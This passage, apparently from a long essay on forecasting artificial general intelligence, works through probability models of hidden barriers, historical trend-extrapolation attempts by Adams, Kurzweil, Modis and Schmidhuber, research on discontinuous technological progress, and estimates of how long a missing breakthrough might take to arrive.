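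Brain size alone can't explain intelligence, because an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours. The arrangement of neurons must also matter. The comparison is still better than an analogy with chess programs or monkeys, because it is about something known to produce intelligence. It makes the idea that a fairly simple design can become much more capable as it grows more believable, but it doesn't show that today's designs are the right kind.

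Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten also argues from methods that worked on more than one task. He distinguishes a learning method from what it learns. A formula that scores prisoners for parole will never play chess. But when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied its Go program AlphaZero to chess, the program reached world-champion strength within a day by playing against itself, and then did the same with the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind had also trained agents in a simulated world of obstacle courses, and they could play games they had not been taught, such as hide-and-seek, at the first attempt.

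The likelihood ratio is higher when one method learns three games than when Deep Blue succeeded at one, because learning all three would be more surprising if every task needed its own special design. How much higher depends on how different the tasks are. Go, chess and shogi all have exact rules and a clear winner, and Alexander agreed that AlphaZero could not learn to design rockets, because rocket design is not a board game it can practise against itself.

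Alexander also listed advantages that people still had over machines in 2021: they have bodies that collect experience of the world, and they learn to walk or talk with far less practice. He thought a larger system might make up the difference in practice. So he and Dreyfus agree that a forecaster must give a reason, and Alexander thinks he has one. A sceptic has to find fault with that reason, and can't just repeat that progress so far is only a first step.

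### Why the same successes move people differently

A small model shows how two reasonable people can watch the same series of successes and end up far apart. Suppose that ten steps lead to AGI. Either nothing blocks the way or there is one barrier that the present approach can't pass, and at the start these are equally likely. After some steps have succeeded, the chance that there is no barrier is

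1 / (1 + q),

where q is the chance that a barrier, if there is one, lies further on.

If any barrier is equally likely to be at each of the ten steps, then q is 0.5 after five successes, and the chance of a clear path is 1 / 1.5 = 67%. After nine successes, q is 0.1 and the chance is 91%. But for someone who thinks any barrier must be at the last step, q is 1 throughout. Nine successes were certain with or without a barrier, so the chance stays at 50%.

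| Where a barrier would be, if there is one | After 1 success | After 5 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at every step | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| More likely at later steps, in proportion to the step's number | 50% | 58% | 85% |
| Always at the last step | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Bar-Hillel's view, that the later steps are much harder, is closest to the middle row. Even in the top row, a single success moves the forecast by only three points, so his warning about first steps is right on almost any assumption. The warning gets weaker as successes add up, unless there is a reason to think the barrier is at the end. Mitchell's point about easy and hard tasks is such a reason. If researchers first solve the tasks that are easy for machines, we should expect a long run of successes whether or not there is a barrier.

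The model assumes that everyone knows there are ten steps. If there are a thousand and the barrier could be at any of them, nine successes raise the chance of a clear path from 50% to only 50.2%, which is the monkey's position after nine branches. The model also assumes that every success is a step on the path. A program that plays book openings would do so whether or not there was a barrier, so it shouldn't count as a success.

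People can also become more confident about the whole path while becoming more nervous about the next step. In the top row, the chance that the next step is the blocked one rises from 5% to 9% after nine successes, because there are fewer steps left where a barrier could be.

Some sceptics move the barrier each time a system passes it, from chess to translation and then to mathematics. That is a mistake only if they had expected the system to fail at the earlier step. In that case they were using something like the top row, and ought to become less sceptical when the step succeeds. Sceptics who always meant the last step need not change their view, but they should be able to say what that step is. A barrier in this model blocks only the present approach. People may get round it with a new idea, and how long that takes is a separate question.

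### Barriers that people named in advance

The optimists' dated predictions, which can be checked against the record, explain why the fallacy needed a name. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon said in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and that Elon Musk promised in 2019 to have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road a year later. In both cases people had seen something impressive and assumed the rest would follow on schedule.

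The sceptics' predictions about language models have had a mixed record too. In early 2025 Bergstrom and West mocked people who admitted that language models couldn't yet do mathematics but expected them to improve. They thought the models were "certain to improve somewhat" but would run into fundamental limits. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI released the top tier of its FrontierMath test, made up of research-level problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

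Those figures come from slightly different tests, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut the top tier from 50 problems to 43. These differences can't explain the change, because even if 42% of the original top tier had been impossible to answer, a perfect solver would have scored 58%. Bergstrom and West were right about mathematics when they wrote, but an expectation of modest improvement turned out badly wrong within two years.

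They mentioned scientific papers alongside mathematics, and the doubt about papers has held up better. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are not many, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, a mathematician can often check a proof line by line, whereas deciding whether an experiment was worth doing takes judgement that is harder to test and probably harder to train.

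A more basic doubt is whether AI systems can handle unfamiliar situations. Bergstrom and West quote the writer Ted Chiang, who pointed out that a self-driving car trained on millions of miles can still hit an overturned lorry because its training data contain so few of them, while a person taking a first driving lesson knows to stop. Mitchell had similarly argued in 2021 that a machine that has really learned something should be able to use it in a new context.

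ARC-AGI-3 comes close to measuring this because its environments are unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026, although people can solve every environment. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. A sceptic who had named this test as a barrier in March should have changed their mind by September. A sceptic who was thinking of lorries need not have, since the environments are small computer games in which mistakes hurt nobody and the player can try again.

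Bergstrom and West also expected that companies would soon run out of human writing, and that models trained on other models' output would get worse. They compare this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, and so on a hundred times. Experiments that train each model on the previous model's output do show this effect. But photocopies fade because nobody checks them against the original, whereas some model output can be checked. AlphaZero trained entirely on games it played against itself and kept improving, because the rules of the game determined who had won. AI companies now do something similar with mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The rise in scores since early 2025 is strong evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence about essays or advice, which no program can reliably grade.

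Serious people still argue that some barriers, including reliability, are real. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if language models disappointed people economically, reliability would be the reason, though he didn't expect them to disappoint. The testing organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, that length was at least 16 hours.

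Half the time is not good enough for most jobs. As a rough guide, suppose that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of a task. The chance of finishing a task of t hours is then

2^(−t / 16).

The system would succeed at 71% of eight-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about 14 minutes. To reach 99% on eight-hour tasks, METR's figure would have to rise to about 550 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. People also fail at some tasks that take a day, so 99% may be a harsh standard. But the calculation shows how a system can astonish researchers and still need someone to check its work. It does not settle whether reliability is a barrier or just requires much more of the same progress, because the length of task has been growing and METR has not found a point at which it stops.

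The other barrier sceptics often cite is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A company usually trains a model, releases it, and leaves the network unchanged while people use it. The software around the model can save notes and add them to its input later, and sometimes this is enough. Astra needed an adapter of this sort for its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. But those games are short, whereas employers expect a new employee to be better at the job after six months.

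A fair test of whether an AI system can learn a job would be to give it and a new employee the same work for six months. The system could keep any notes, but the company could not retrain it. If its mistakes become rarer as quickly as the employee's, sceptics will lose one of their best candidates for the last step. If it still makes the same mistakes after six months, then high scores on short tests were not steps towards learning a job.

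## Curves drawn through the past

Arguments over whether one machine was a first step towards another may never be settled. Some people have tried to do so by measuring the pace of technology as a whole and extending the trend into the future. The historian Henry Adams did this more than a century ago, and one of the dates he arrived at was about 2025.

### Henry Adams and the coal curve

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams measured the progress of society by the power it got from coal. He roughly estimated that this power had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900, which makes a 64-fold increase. By his estimate, people in 1900 were also getting three to four times more power out of each ton than they had sixty years earlier, so coal output only had to reach about 16 to 21 times its 1840 level.

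Adams also applied the rate to ocean steamers. He started with the 30,000 horsepower that could carry a passenger across the ocean in 1905, halved it for every decade back to 1835, and got 234 horsepower. He found this accurate enough for his purposes but named no ship of 1835 to compare it with. The *Great Western*, which began crossing the Atlantic in 1838, had about 750 horsepower. Going from 750 to 30,000 in 67 years means doubling every 12 or 13 years, so his guess of doubling every decade was a bit fast but reasonable.

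He had no statistics for the years before 1820, but wrote that theory "may assume what it likes". He suggested doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and then, for simplicity, extended a uniform rate back to 1400, so most of his five-century curve is guesswork.

The date of 2025 comes from an essay Adams finished in 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted. If the "mechanical" phase ran from 1600 to 1900, the next would last √300, or about 17 years, and the one after that about four. Thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

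Fisher and Severini treat Adams as a forerunner of today's believers in runaway progress, and report his prediction as a near-vertical rise by or before 2025. But Adams gave 2025 only as a fallback, in case the mechanical phase lasted a hundred years longer than he assumed. That phase would then last 400 years and end in 2000. The next would last √400 = 20 years, until 2020, and the one after that √20 ≈ 4.5 years, until about 2025. He called the difference between this date and his main one negligible.

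A worse problem with Adams's rule is that the result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The phase after that would last less than eight months, and the whole sequence would have ended by 1906, before Adams wrote the essay. If time is measured in decades, the sequence ends in about 1978. Adams could have reached almost any year by changing the unit, so the 2025 date is not impressive.

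### Exponentials and S-curves

The best-known modern version is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). As Fisher and Severini explain it, Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argues that a new one takes over, builds on the old one and rises more steeply, so overall progress stays exponential. His curve runs from the Big Bang to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in what he calls the Singularity.

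One of Kurzweil's central charts uses data collected by the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks Kurzweil drew the wrong conclusion from them. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster as their numbers grow, until they begin to run out of grass. The standard formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

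where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when growth is halfway there, and α sets the steepness. Early on, this is almost the same as an exponential. Once growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by

p / (1 − p).

At 1% of the ceiling the two curves differ by 1%, at 13% they differ by 15%, and at the halfway point the exponential is twice as high. Modis thinks most people could tell them apart at 13%.

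The argument so far is purely mathematical, and Kurzweil accepts that the exponential must eventually bend, but he expects this to happen only after the Singularity. To rule that out, Modis needs the further premise that nothing below about a tenth of its ceiling can seriously affect society. Anything already changing the world would then have perhaps seven to fourteen times its present size left to grow.

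He supports the premise with American oil production, world population and computer chips. His forecast for chips has since proved wrong. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise at most eightfold. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, which puts his limit at about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a single chip released in 2021, has 57 billion.

His forecast of internet use did even worse. Modis wrote that use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, and that the European Union would stop near 67%. The rest of the world would go from 18% to 33% in ten years. More than 90% of Americans are now online, and so are about nine in ten people in the EU. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that two thirds of the world's population used the internet in 2023. The United States and the EU have only about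 a tenth of the world's people, so even if all of them were online, the figure for everyone else would be at least

(67 − 10) / 90 ≈ 63%.

Modis did expect another wave of growth in Africa, China and India, but only after a lull of about a decade.

An S-curve is easy to fit to past data, but its ceiling is much harder to estimate and can depend on where the data start. Modis's curve for world population since the time of Christ reaches a ceiling of 1,750 billion people by the year 2700. Even the low end of his 75% margin of error is over 400 billion. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, fits the same kind of curve to population since 1950 and forecasts 9 billion for 2040.

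### Measuring change by milestones

The chart that Kurzweil borrowed from Modis shows 28 major events, from the Big Bang to the internet, and how quickly each followed the last. To make it, Modis collected 302 events from 15 lists and merged the ones that clustered together. He acknowledges that one list came without dates, which he added himself, that another was his own guesses, and that a third included an assignment a biology professor had posted for his class.

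To turn the events into a curve, he defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important. It follows that

change = constant / years until the next milestone.

The curve is calculated only from the gaps between dates, with a shorter gap counted as more change. Nobody has measured the change itself. Modis later decided that AI was the next milestone and had arrived in 2023 rather than 2033, which shortened the gap after the internet from 38 years to 28. This raised the change he credited to the internet by about a third, though nothing about the internet was different.

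Still, the method does make forecasts. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) sets them out. If the milestones followed an S-curve, the next would come in 2033 and another in 2078. If they followed an exponential, five would arrive between 2009 and 2021. Updating his work after a talk in 2021, Modis wrote that none of the five had appeared and took this as evidence against the exponential.

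That was a fair test, and the exponential failed it. But the S-curve missed too. By Modis's own count, the next milestone came in 2023, ten years before the S-curve's date for it and fourteen years after the date of the first of the exponential's five. He refitted the S-curve with AI included and now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. He also chooses the milestones himself, and someone who included smartphones or gene editing would have scored both forecasts differently.

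### The end of history in 1540

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), shows how easily a list of milestones can produce a date. He imagines a historian in 1525 looking back over recent breakthroughs. Printing with movable type reached the West around 1444. Columbus reached America 48 years later, in 1492, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If each gap is half as long as the last, the remaining gaps are 12 years, 6, 3 and so on, and they add up to a finite total:

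48 + 24 + 12 + 6 + … = 48 / (1 − ½) = 96 years.

History therefore ends in 1444 + 96 = 1540.

Schmidhuber had made his own list of historical events, with dates that converge on 2040. The first is 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, then 256, then 128, and so on to the present. He allows an error of not much more than 10% on each date. The list starts with modern humans leaving Africa, farming and writing come a few steps later, and personal computers and the web are near the end.

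The margin sounds strict but isn't. A 10% window around each date covers

ln(1.1 / 0.9) / ln 2 ≈ 29%

of the ground between one date and the next, if we measure in proportion to the distance from 2040. Suppose that a historian can choose among five notable events for each gap, scattered at random on that scale. The chance that at least one lands in a given window is 1 − 0.71⁵ ≈ 82%. With ten events to choose from, it is 97%.

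Some of Schmidhuber's events also fall outside the windows. Eight lifetimes before 2040 is 1400, give or take 64 years. He puts there both the Mongol empire, which was at its largest more than a century earlier, and the Reformation, which began in 1517.

He asks readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963, would like to see the convergence, and can't expect to live long past 2040. He also tentatively suggests a less exciting explanation. People may give equal amounts of memory to the events of one to two lifetimes ago, two to four lifetimes ago, and four to eight lifetimes ago. Important events would then always seem to be speeding up, and people living later would place the point of convergence later.

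| Forecaster | Year of writing | Date of convergence | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's imaginary historian | 1525 | 1540 | 15 |
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 | 12 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | About 2045 | 40 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | About 2040 | 34 |

Modis has considered the same explanation. When somebody told him to add Facebook to his milestones because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. But he thinks his most important events would survive the passage of time. His curve also depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything that important. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of forgetting, but it doesn't help with the choice among the many events that people do remember.

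This doesn't mean that acceleration is an illusion. Coal output and transistor counts did grow very fast, and anyone can check those figures without having to judge which historical events mattered.

### Looking for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took a more careful approach in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Its researchers tracked measurable quantities such as ship size, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. They looked for discontinuities, meaning jumps worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

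The George Washington Bridge in New York is one of their cases. Here is a simple version of the calculation. The record for the longest span stood at 1,595 feet in 1883, with the Brooklyn Bridge, and at 1,850 feet in 1929, with the Ambassador Bridge in Detroit. That is 5.5 feet a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge took the record to 3,500 feet, a gain of 1,650 feet, and

1,650 / 5.5 ≈ 300 years.

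The size of the jump depends on how far back the trend goes. If the trend starts with the Menai Bridge in Wales, which had a span of 577 feet in 1826, the earlier rate is 12.4 feet a year and the jump equals only about 133 years of progress. Either way, it passes AI Impacts' 100-year threshold for a large discontinuity.

The researchers examined 37 trends and found ten events that caused large jumps supported by solid data. These events included the transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons, and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Another 53 events caused jumps that were smaller or less certain.

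About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. That is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers had mostly picked trends where someone already suspected a jump. The trends also cover long periods, and one goes back to the pyramids. In any given year, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large jump, or about 1% per decade. A forecaster estimating the chance of a sudden leap in AI could use either figure, but a decade seems closer to the period most people are asking about.

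In 2022 Rick Korzekwa, one of the researchers, described some patterns he had noticed but had not tested rigorously. The first version of a new device is almost always terrible. The bomber that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 barely made it, and the first laser had little practical use. Theodore Maiman won the race to build it partly because his rivals were attempting designs that were more useful but harder to get right. Progress tends to speed up after the first version, which leaves plenty of easy improvements. Progress before the first version has often been fast too, in ways that few people remember. Before lasers, for example, engineers on the Manhattan Project made explosive flashes far brighter than any earlier lamp.

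Newcomen's wasteful engine fits the first pattern well. Computer chips are an exception to the second, because their progress stayed steady through large changes in the underlying technology. Korzekwa drew most of his cases from a project to find jumps, so the patterns may not hold for inventions that arrived without a jump.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would progress in jumps. Christiano expected gradual progress, which he had defined in 2018 to mean that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by about 3%.

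He argued that if a machine would be enormously valuable, a slightly worse one would be valuable too, so somebody would build and sell it first. He expected jumps mainly in areas where few people were trying. With billions of dollars going into AI, companies should find most of the intermediate steps.

Yudkowsky thought that AI might have only a modest effect on the economy until it crossed some threshold, and then change everything before the economy had time to adjust. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet humans went to the Moon. He has also often used the example of nuclear chain reactions. If each fission causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out, but if it causes 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many fissions after 10,000 generations. Nobody could have predicted the effect of such a small improvement in the reactor by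 plotting its power output beforehand.

People who argue that progress is gradual can cite the steam engine. Savery, Newcomen, Smeaton and Watt each improved on machines or ideas that already existed, and judged by duty (the work done per unit of coal), none of the famous improvements after Newcomen did much more than double the previous best. This is a good example of Christiano's point, because mine owners paid for every saving in coal. But starting the comparison with Newcomen's engine favors the gradual view. The amount of water a steam engine could safely raise from the bottom of a deep mine was zero until Newcomen.

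Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on, because they expected much the same things in the near future. But Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard, according to the olympiad's graders.

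Yudkowsky deserves some credit for his forecast. The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, so someone who had thought the two forecasters equally reliable should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. But both thought the outcome unlikely, and the result mostly shows that progress was faster than either expected. Fast progress can still be gradual, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether AI will change the world in a jump.

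### Choosing the measure afterwards

The atomic bomb is evidence against the claim that technology usually advances smoothly. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of some 15,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3,400 times its own weight. The best conventional explosives were less than twice as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts found that this jump in explosive power per unit of weight was equal to thousands of years of earlier progress.

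On another measure there was no clear jump at all. The American government spent about $1.2 billion on the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched the bomb's uranium. Charging all of that to one bomb gives

$1.2 billion / 15,000 = $80,000

for each tonne of TNT it replaced, which is far more than a tonne of TNT cost. The plants went on producing uranium, so later bombs were much cheaper, but explosive power per dollar did not leap in 1945.

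Critics of the gradual view say it predicts nothing, because it can be made to fit any outcome afterwards. An invention has hundreds of features, and someone who knows how things turned out can nearly always find one that rose smoothly. If a superintelligent machine appeared next week, a future economist could draw a line through its successive versions and call each a modest improvement on the last. The critics think a forecaster in 1939 would have done better to ignore the history of explosives and use the masses of uranium nuclei and their fragments to calculate how much energy fission can release.

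The advice about physics is good when there is physics to apply. Nobody has the equivalent of a table of masses for intelligence, so people looked for trends instead.

Korzekwa answers the rest by saying that he was describing what usually happens, not a law, and that the exceptions have causes we can learn from. Enriched uranium was so scarce, and the war so urgent, that the physicists had strong reason to solve the practical problems before they built anything. Lasers are at least as big an improvement on ordinary lamps as nuclear weapons are on TNT, but a laser was cheap to build, so Maiman could make one that was nearly useless and let others improve it.

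That reply works as long as people count the exceptions. AI Impacts published both the result that showed a jump for the bomb and the one that didn't, so readers can ask which measure people cared about at the time. In 1945, generals cared a great deal that one aircraft could destroy a city. Counting exceptions could disprove the claim that most measures of most technologies move smoothly, but not the claim that some measure always does.

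### Measures chosen before the results

AI researchers can choose a measure now, rather than in hindsight, and see whether later systems stay on the curve drawn through earlier ones.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, is one such measure. METR introduced it in March 2025 and drew the trend back to 2019, so the early part was history by then. Everything since has been a real test. METR's first estimate was that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and it later put the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. Thirteen months on, the trend implied

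60 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 217 minutes,

or about three and a half hours. By then Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16. So the original forecast was wrong, and much too slow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later readings by other organizations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, come to about four months.

The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests into one scale. On Epoch AI's figures, the best model's score has risen like this:

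| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. At that rate, the best score would have risen from 150 to about 166 by September 2026. Astra scored 167, so the forecast was close.

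In the last six months of that period, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7%. Christiano could cite the index and Yudkowsky could cite ARC-AGI-3 to describe the same models. An average over many tests usually looks smoother than any one of them, and a system can gain a dangerous or valuable new ability without changing the average much.

Both measures have other limits. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones. A correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is far too little to make them fit the seven-month trend. The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary, so a rise from 150 to 167 doesn't mean a model is 11% more intelligent. No score on the index marks AGI.

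The time horizon is easier to interpret. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a month's work around May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and around March 2028 if it doubles every seven. But METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear goals and automatic scoring, and a system that completes half of such tasks might do very badly at a job where nobody has defined success.

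Modis's question about ceilings applies here too, but the data aren't yet precise enough to settle it. METR's time horizon estimates for recent models are uncertain by about a factor of two or more in each direction. By the formula for S-curves, an exponential reaches twice the value of the matching S-curve only when the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. If the time horizon is on an S-curve, METR might not be able to detect the bend until only one doubling is left.

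## When an idea is still missing

A trend can also slow because an approach has reached its limits. In the 1760s engineers could still make Newcomen's engine bigger, and Smeaton was about to nearly double its efficiency, but the larger gains required Watt's separate condenser. Sceptics may be right that today's AI lacks an idea as important as that one. Many of them conclude that AGI is too far away to worry about, but that conclusion requires an estimate of how long such ideas usually take to find.

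### Scott Alexander's estimate

In May 2026, Scott Alexander listed six landmarks in the development of current language models at Astral Codex Ten. The last four are modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. The one before them dates from 1967. He treats the landmarks as a family tree in which today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, and he asks how far back a chatbot's common ancestor with an AGI would be.

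Alexander thinks an AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The sceptics he has in mind, Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, mostly object to the step from deep learning to transformers. He therefore thinks they are asking for an advance as large as the transformer or, at most, deep learning. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so he guesses that another advance like it would take nine more years. He guesses sixteen years for another advance like deep learning.

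This is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has gone on for a certain time will go on for about as long again. In its full form, if a years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than y further years is

a / (a + y).

The formula assumes that we are at a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap already behind us is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. We have more than y years to wait only if that share is less than a / (a + y), which has a probability of a / (a + y). The median wait is therefore a, and there is a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than a / 3.

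| Size of the missing advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander relies on the early dates. He says that even people who insist a new paradigm is needed should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when people who think language models will suffice expect AGI. But a sceptic can point out that the same table gives a 25% chance of waiting until after 2053, or even 2074, so the formula makes it hard to be confident of either a short wait or a long one.

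The answer also depends on how we measure the size of an advance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If step-by-step reasoning was as large an advance as the transformer, the last advance of that size came only two years ago, and the formula gives even odds of another by 2028. A sceptic could reply that reasoning models are still transformers, so they are a refinement however much they raised the scores.

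### The formula in the age of Newcomen

Suppose somebody had used Alexander's method to forecast the next great improvement in steam engines after Newcomen's engine of 1712. That improvement was the separate condenser, which Watt did not think of until 1765.

| Year of asking | Years since Newcomen | Median forecast | Chance given to 1765 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1720 | 8 | 1728 | 15% |
| 1740 | 28 | 1768 | 53% |
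| 1760 | 48 | 1808 | 91% |

Anyone could make the method look good or bad by choosing the year of the forecast. The forecast made in 1740 looks very accurate, but the one made in 1720 puts the idea 37 years too early. In 1760, the formula would have given only a 9% chance of an idea within five years, which is what actually happened.

The history of steam can't show whether the formula works, because a gap of any length would have given the same mixture of results. If someone had applied it every year from 1713 to 1764, its median estimate would have been too early in half of those years and too late in the other half. A test would need many gaps between advances, and a rule for choosing when to apply the formula that didn't depend on how long each gap turned out to be.

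People also tend to wonder about the next great idea while they are excited about the last one, rather than at random moments. At those times a is small, so the formula gives a short wait. In December 2017, six months after Google's researchers published the transformer, the formula would have given even odds of an equally large advance by June 2018.

### Other ways to estimate the wait

A simpler model assumes that large advances arrive at random but at a constant average rate. If they come once every m years on average, the chance of waiting more than y years is

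e^(−y / m),

however long ago the last one came. Four of Alexander's landmarks fall in the 59 years since 1967, so m is 14.75 and the median wait is about ten years. If we count only deep learning and the transformer, the median is 20 years. If we start the clock in 2010 and count the three landmarks since then, it is less than four.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dealt with the problem of the hasty start in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He wanted to know what someone should think about AGI if they knew little except that people had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not succeeded. The usual rule for such cases, which is due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of trying. Davidson thought this absurd and used other ambitious research goals to choose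 a more sensible starting chance, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. His estimate by calendar years then comes to roughly

(a + k) / (a + k + y)

for the chance of waiting more than y further years, where k is 300. This is Alexander's formula with k years added to the time already spent waiting. In 2020, after 64 years of trying, it gave a chance of AGI by 2036 of

16 / (64 + 300 + 16) ≈ 4%.

With k set to zero, the answer would have been 20%. Davidson also tried measuring effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computing instead of by years. Both had grown quickly, so the estimates rose, and he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, so his 8% was a starting point to be adjusted for that evidence.

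The same correction works for a missing idea. Suppose that when the transformer appeared, somebody would have expected to wait about ten years for the next advance of that size. Then k is 10, and after nine years without one, the median remaining wait is 19 years instead of nine.

| Method | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance of waiting over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's formula, 9 years since the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 15% |
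| The same, with k = 10 | 6.3 years | 19 years | 28% |
| Constant rate, four landmarks since 1967 | 4.2 years | 10 years | 3% |
| Constant rate, only deep learning and the transformer since 1967 | 8.5 years | 20 years | 18% |
| Constant rate, three landmarks since 2010 | 1.5 years | 3.7 years | Under 0.1% |

These methods give very different medians and differ even more on long waits. But they all give at least a 25% chance of a large new idea within nine years, so Alexander is right that a missing idea is a poor reason to dismiss AGI in the 2030s. His estimate of a 25% chance within three years has much weaker support.

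### Ideas that get harder to find

All these estimates assume that the next idea is about as hard to find as the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb challenged this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an outcome by the number of researchers working to improve it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

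Alexander answers that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. This happened with chips, where the number of researchers grew 18-fold over about 43 years, or 7% a year. If AI ideas become harder to find at the same pace, the field must also grow by 7% a year to keep advancing at a constant rate. It has grown much faster. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received 3,240 papers in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025, an increase of about 27% a year.

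But most of those extra papers may be about the approach that sceptics think is wrong. In the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), a reader quotes François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, who thinks OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years. He says the company's success led other laboratories to stop publishing their best research and drew attention away from everything except language models. If he is right, the number of people looking for the missing idea has grown much more slowly than the field.

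It's also unclear how many of the ideas mattered. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from those years on small models and could explain less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another 10-fold, which leaves a factor of at least

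22,000 / (10 × 10) = 220

to explain. The team's own summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain to innovations that help more as the computer gets bigger. The most important was the switch to the transformer from an older kind of network. This supports Alexander's habit of counting a few large breakthroughs and ignoring the many small ones. It also means that somebody who tries the next great idea on a small computer may think it hardly works. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as weak evidence that the past rate of algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

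### More than one missing idea

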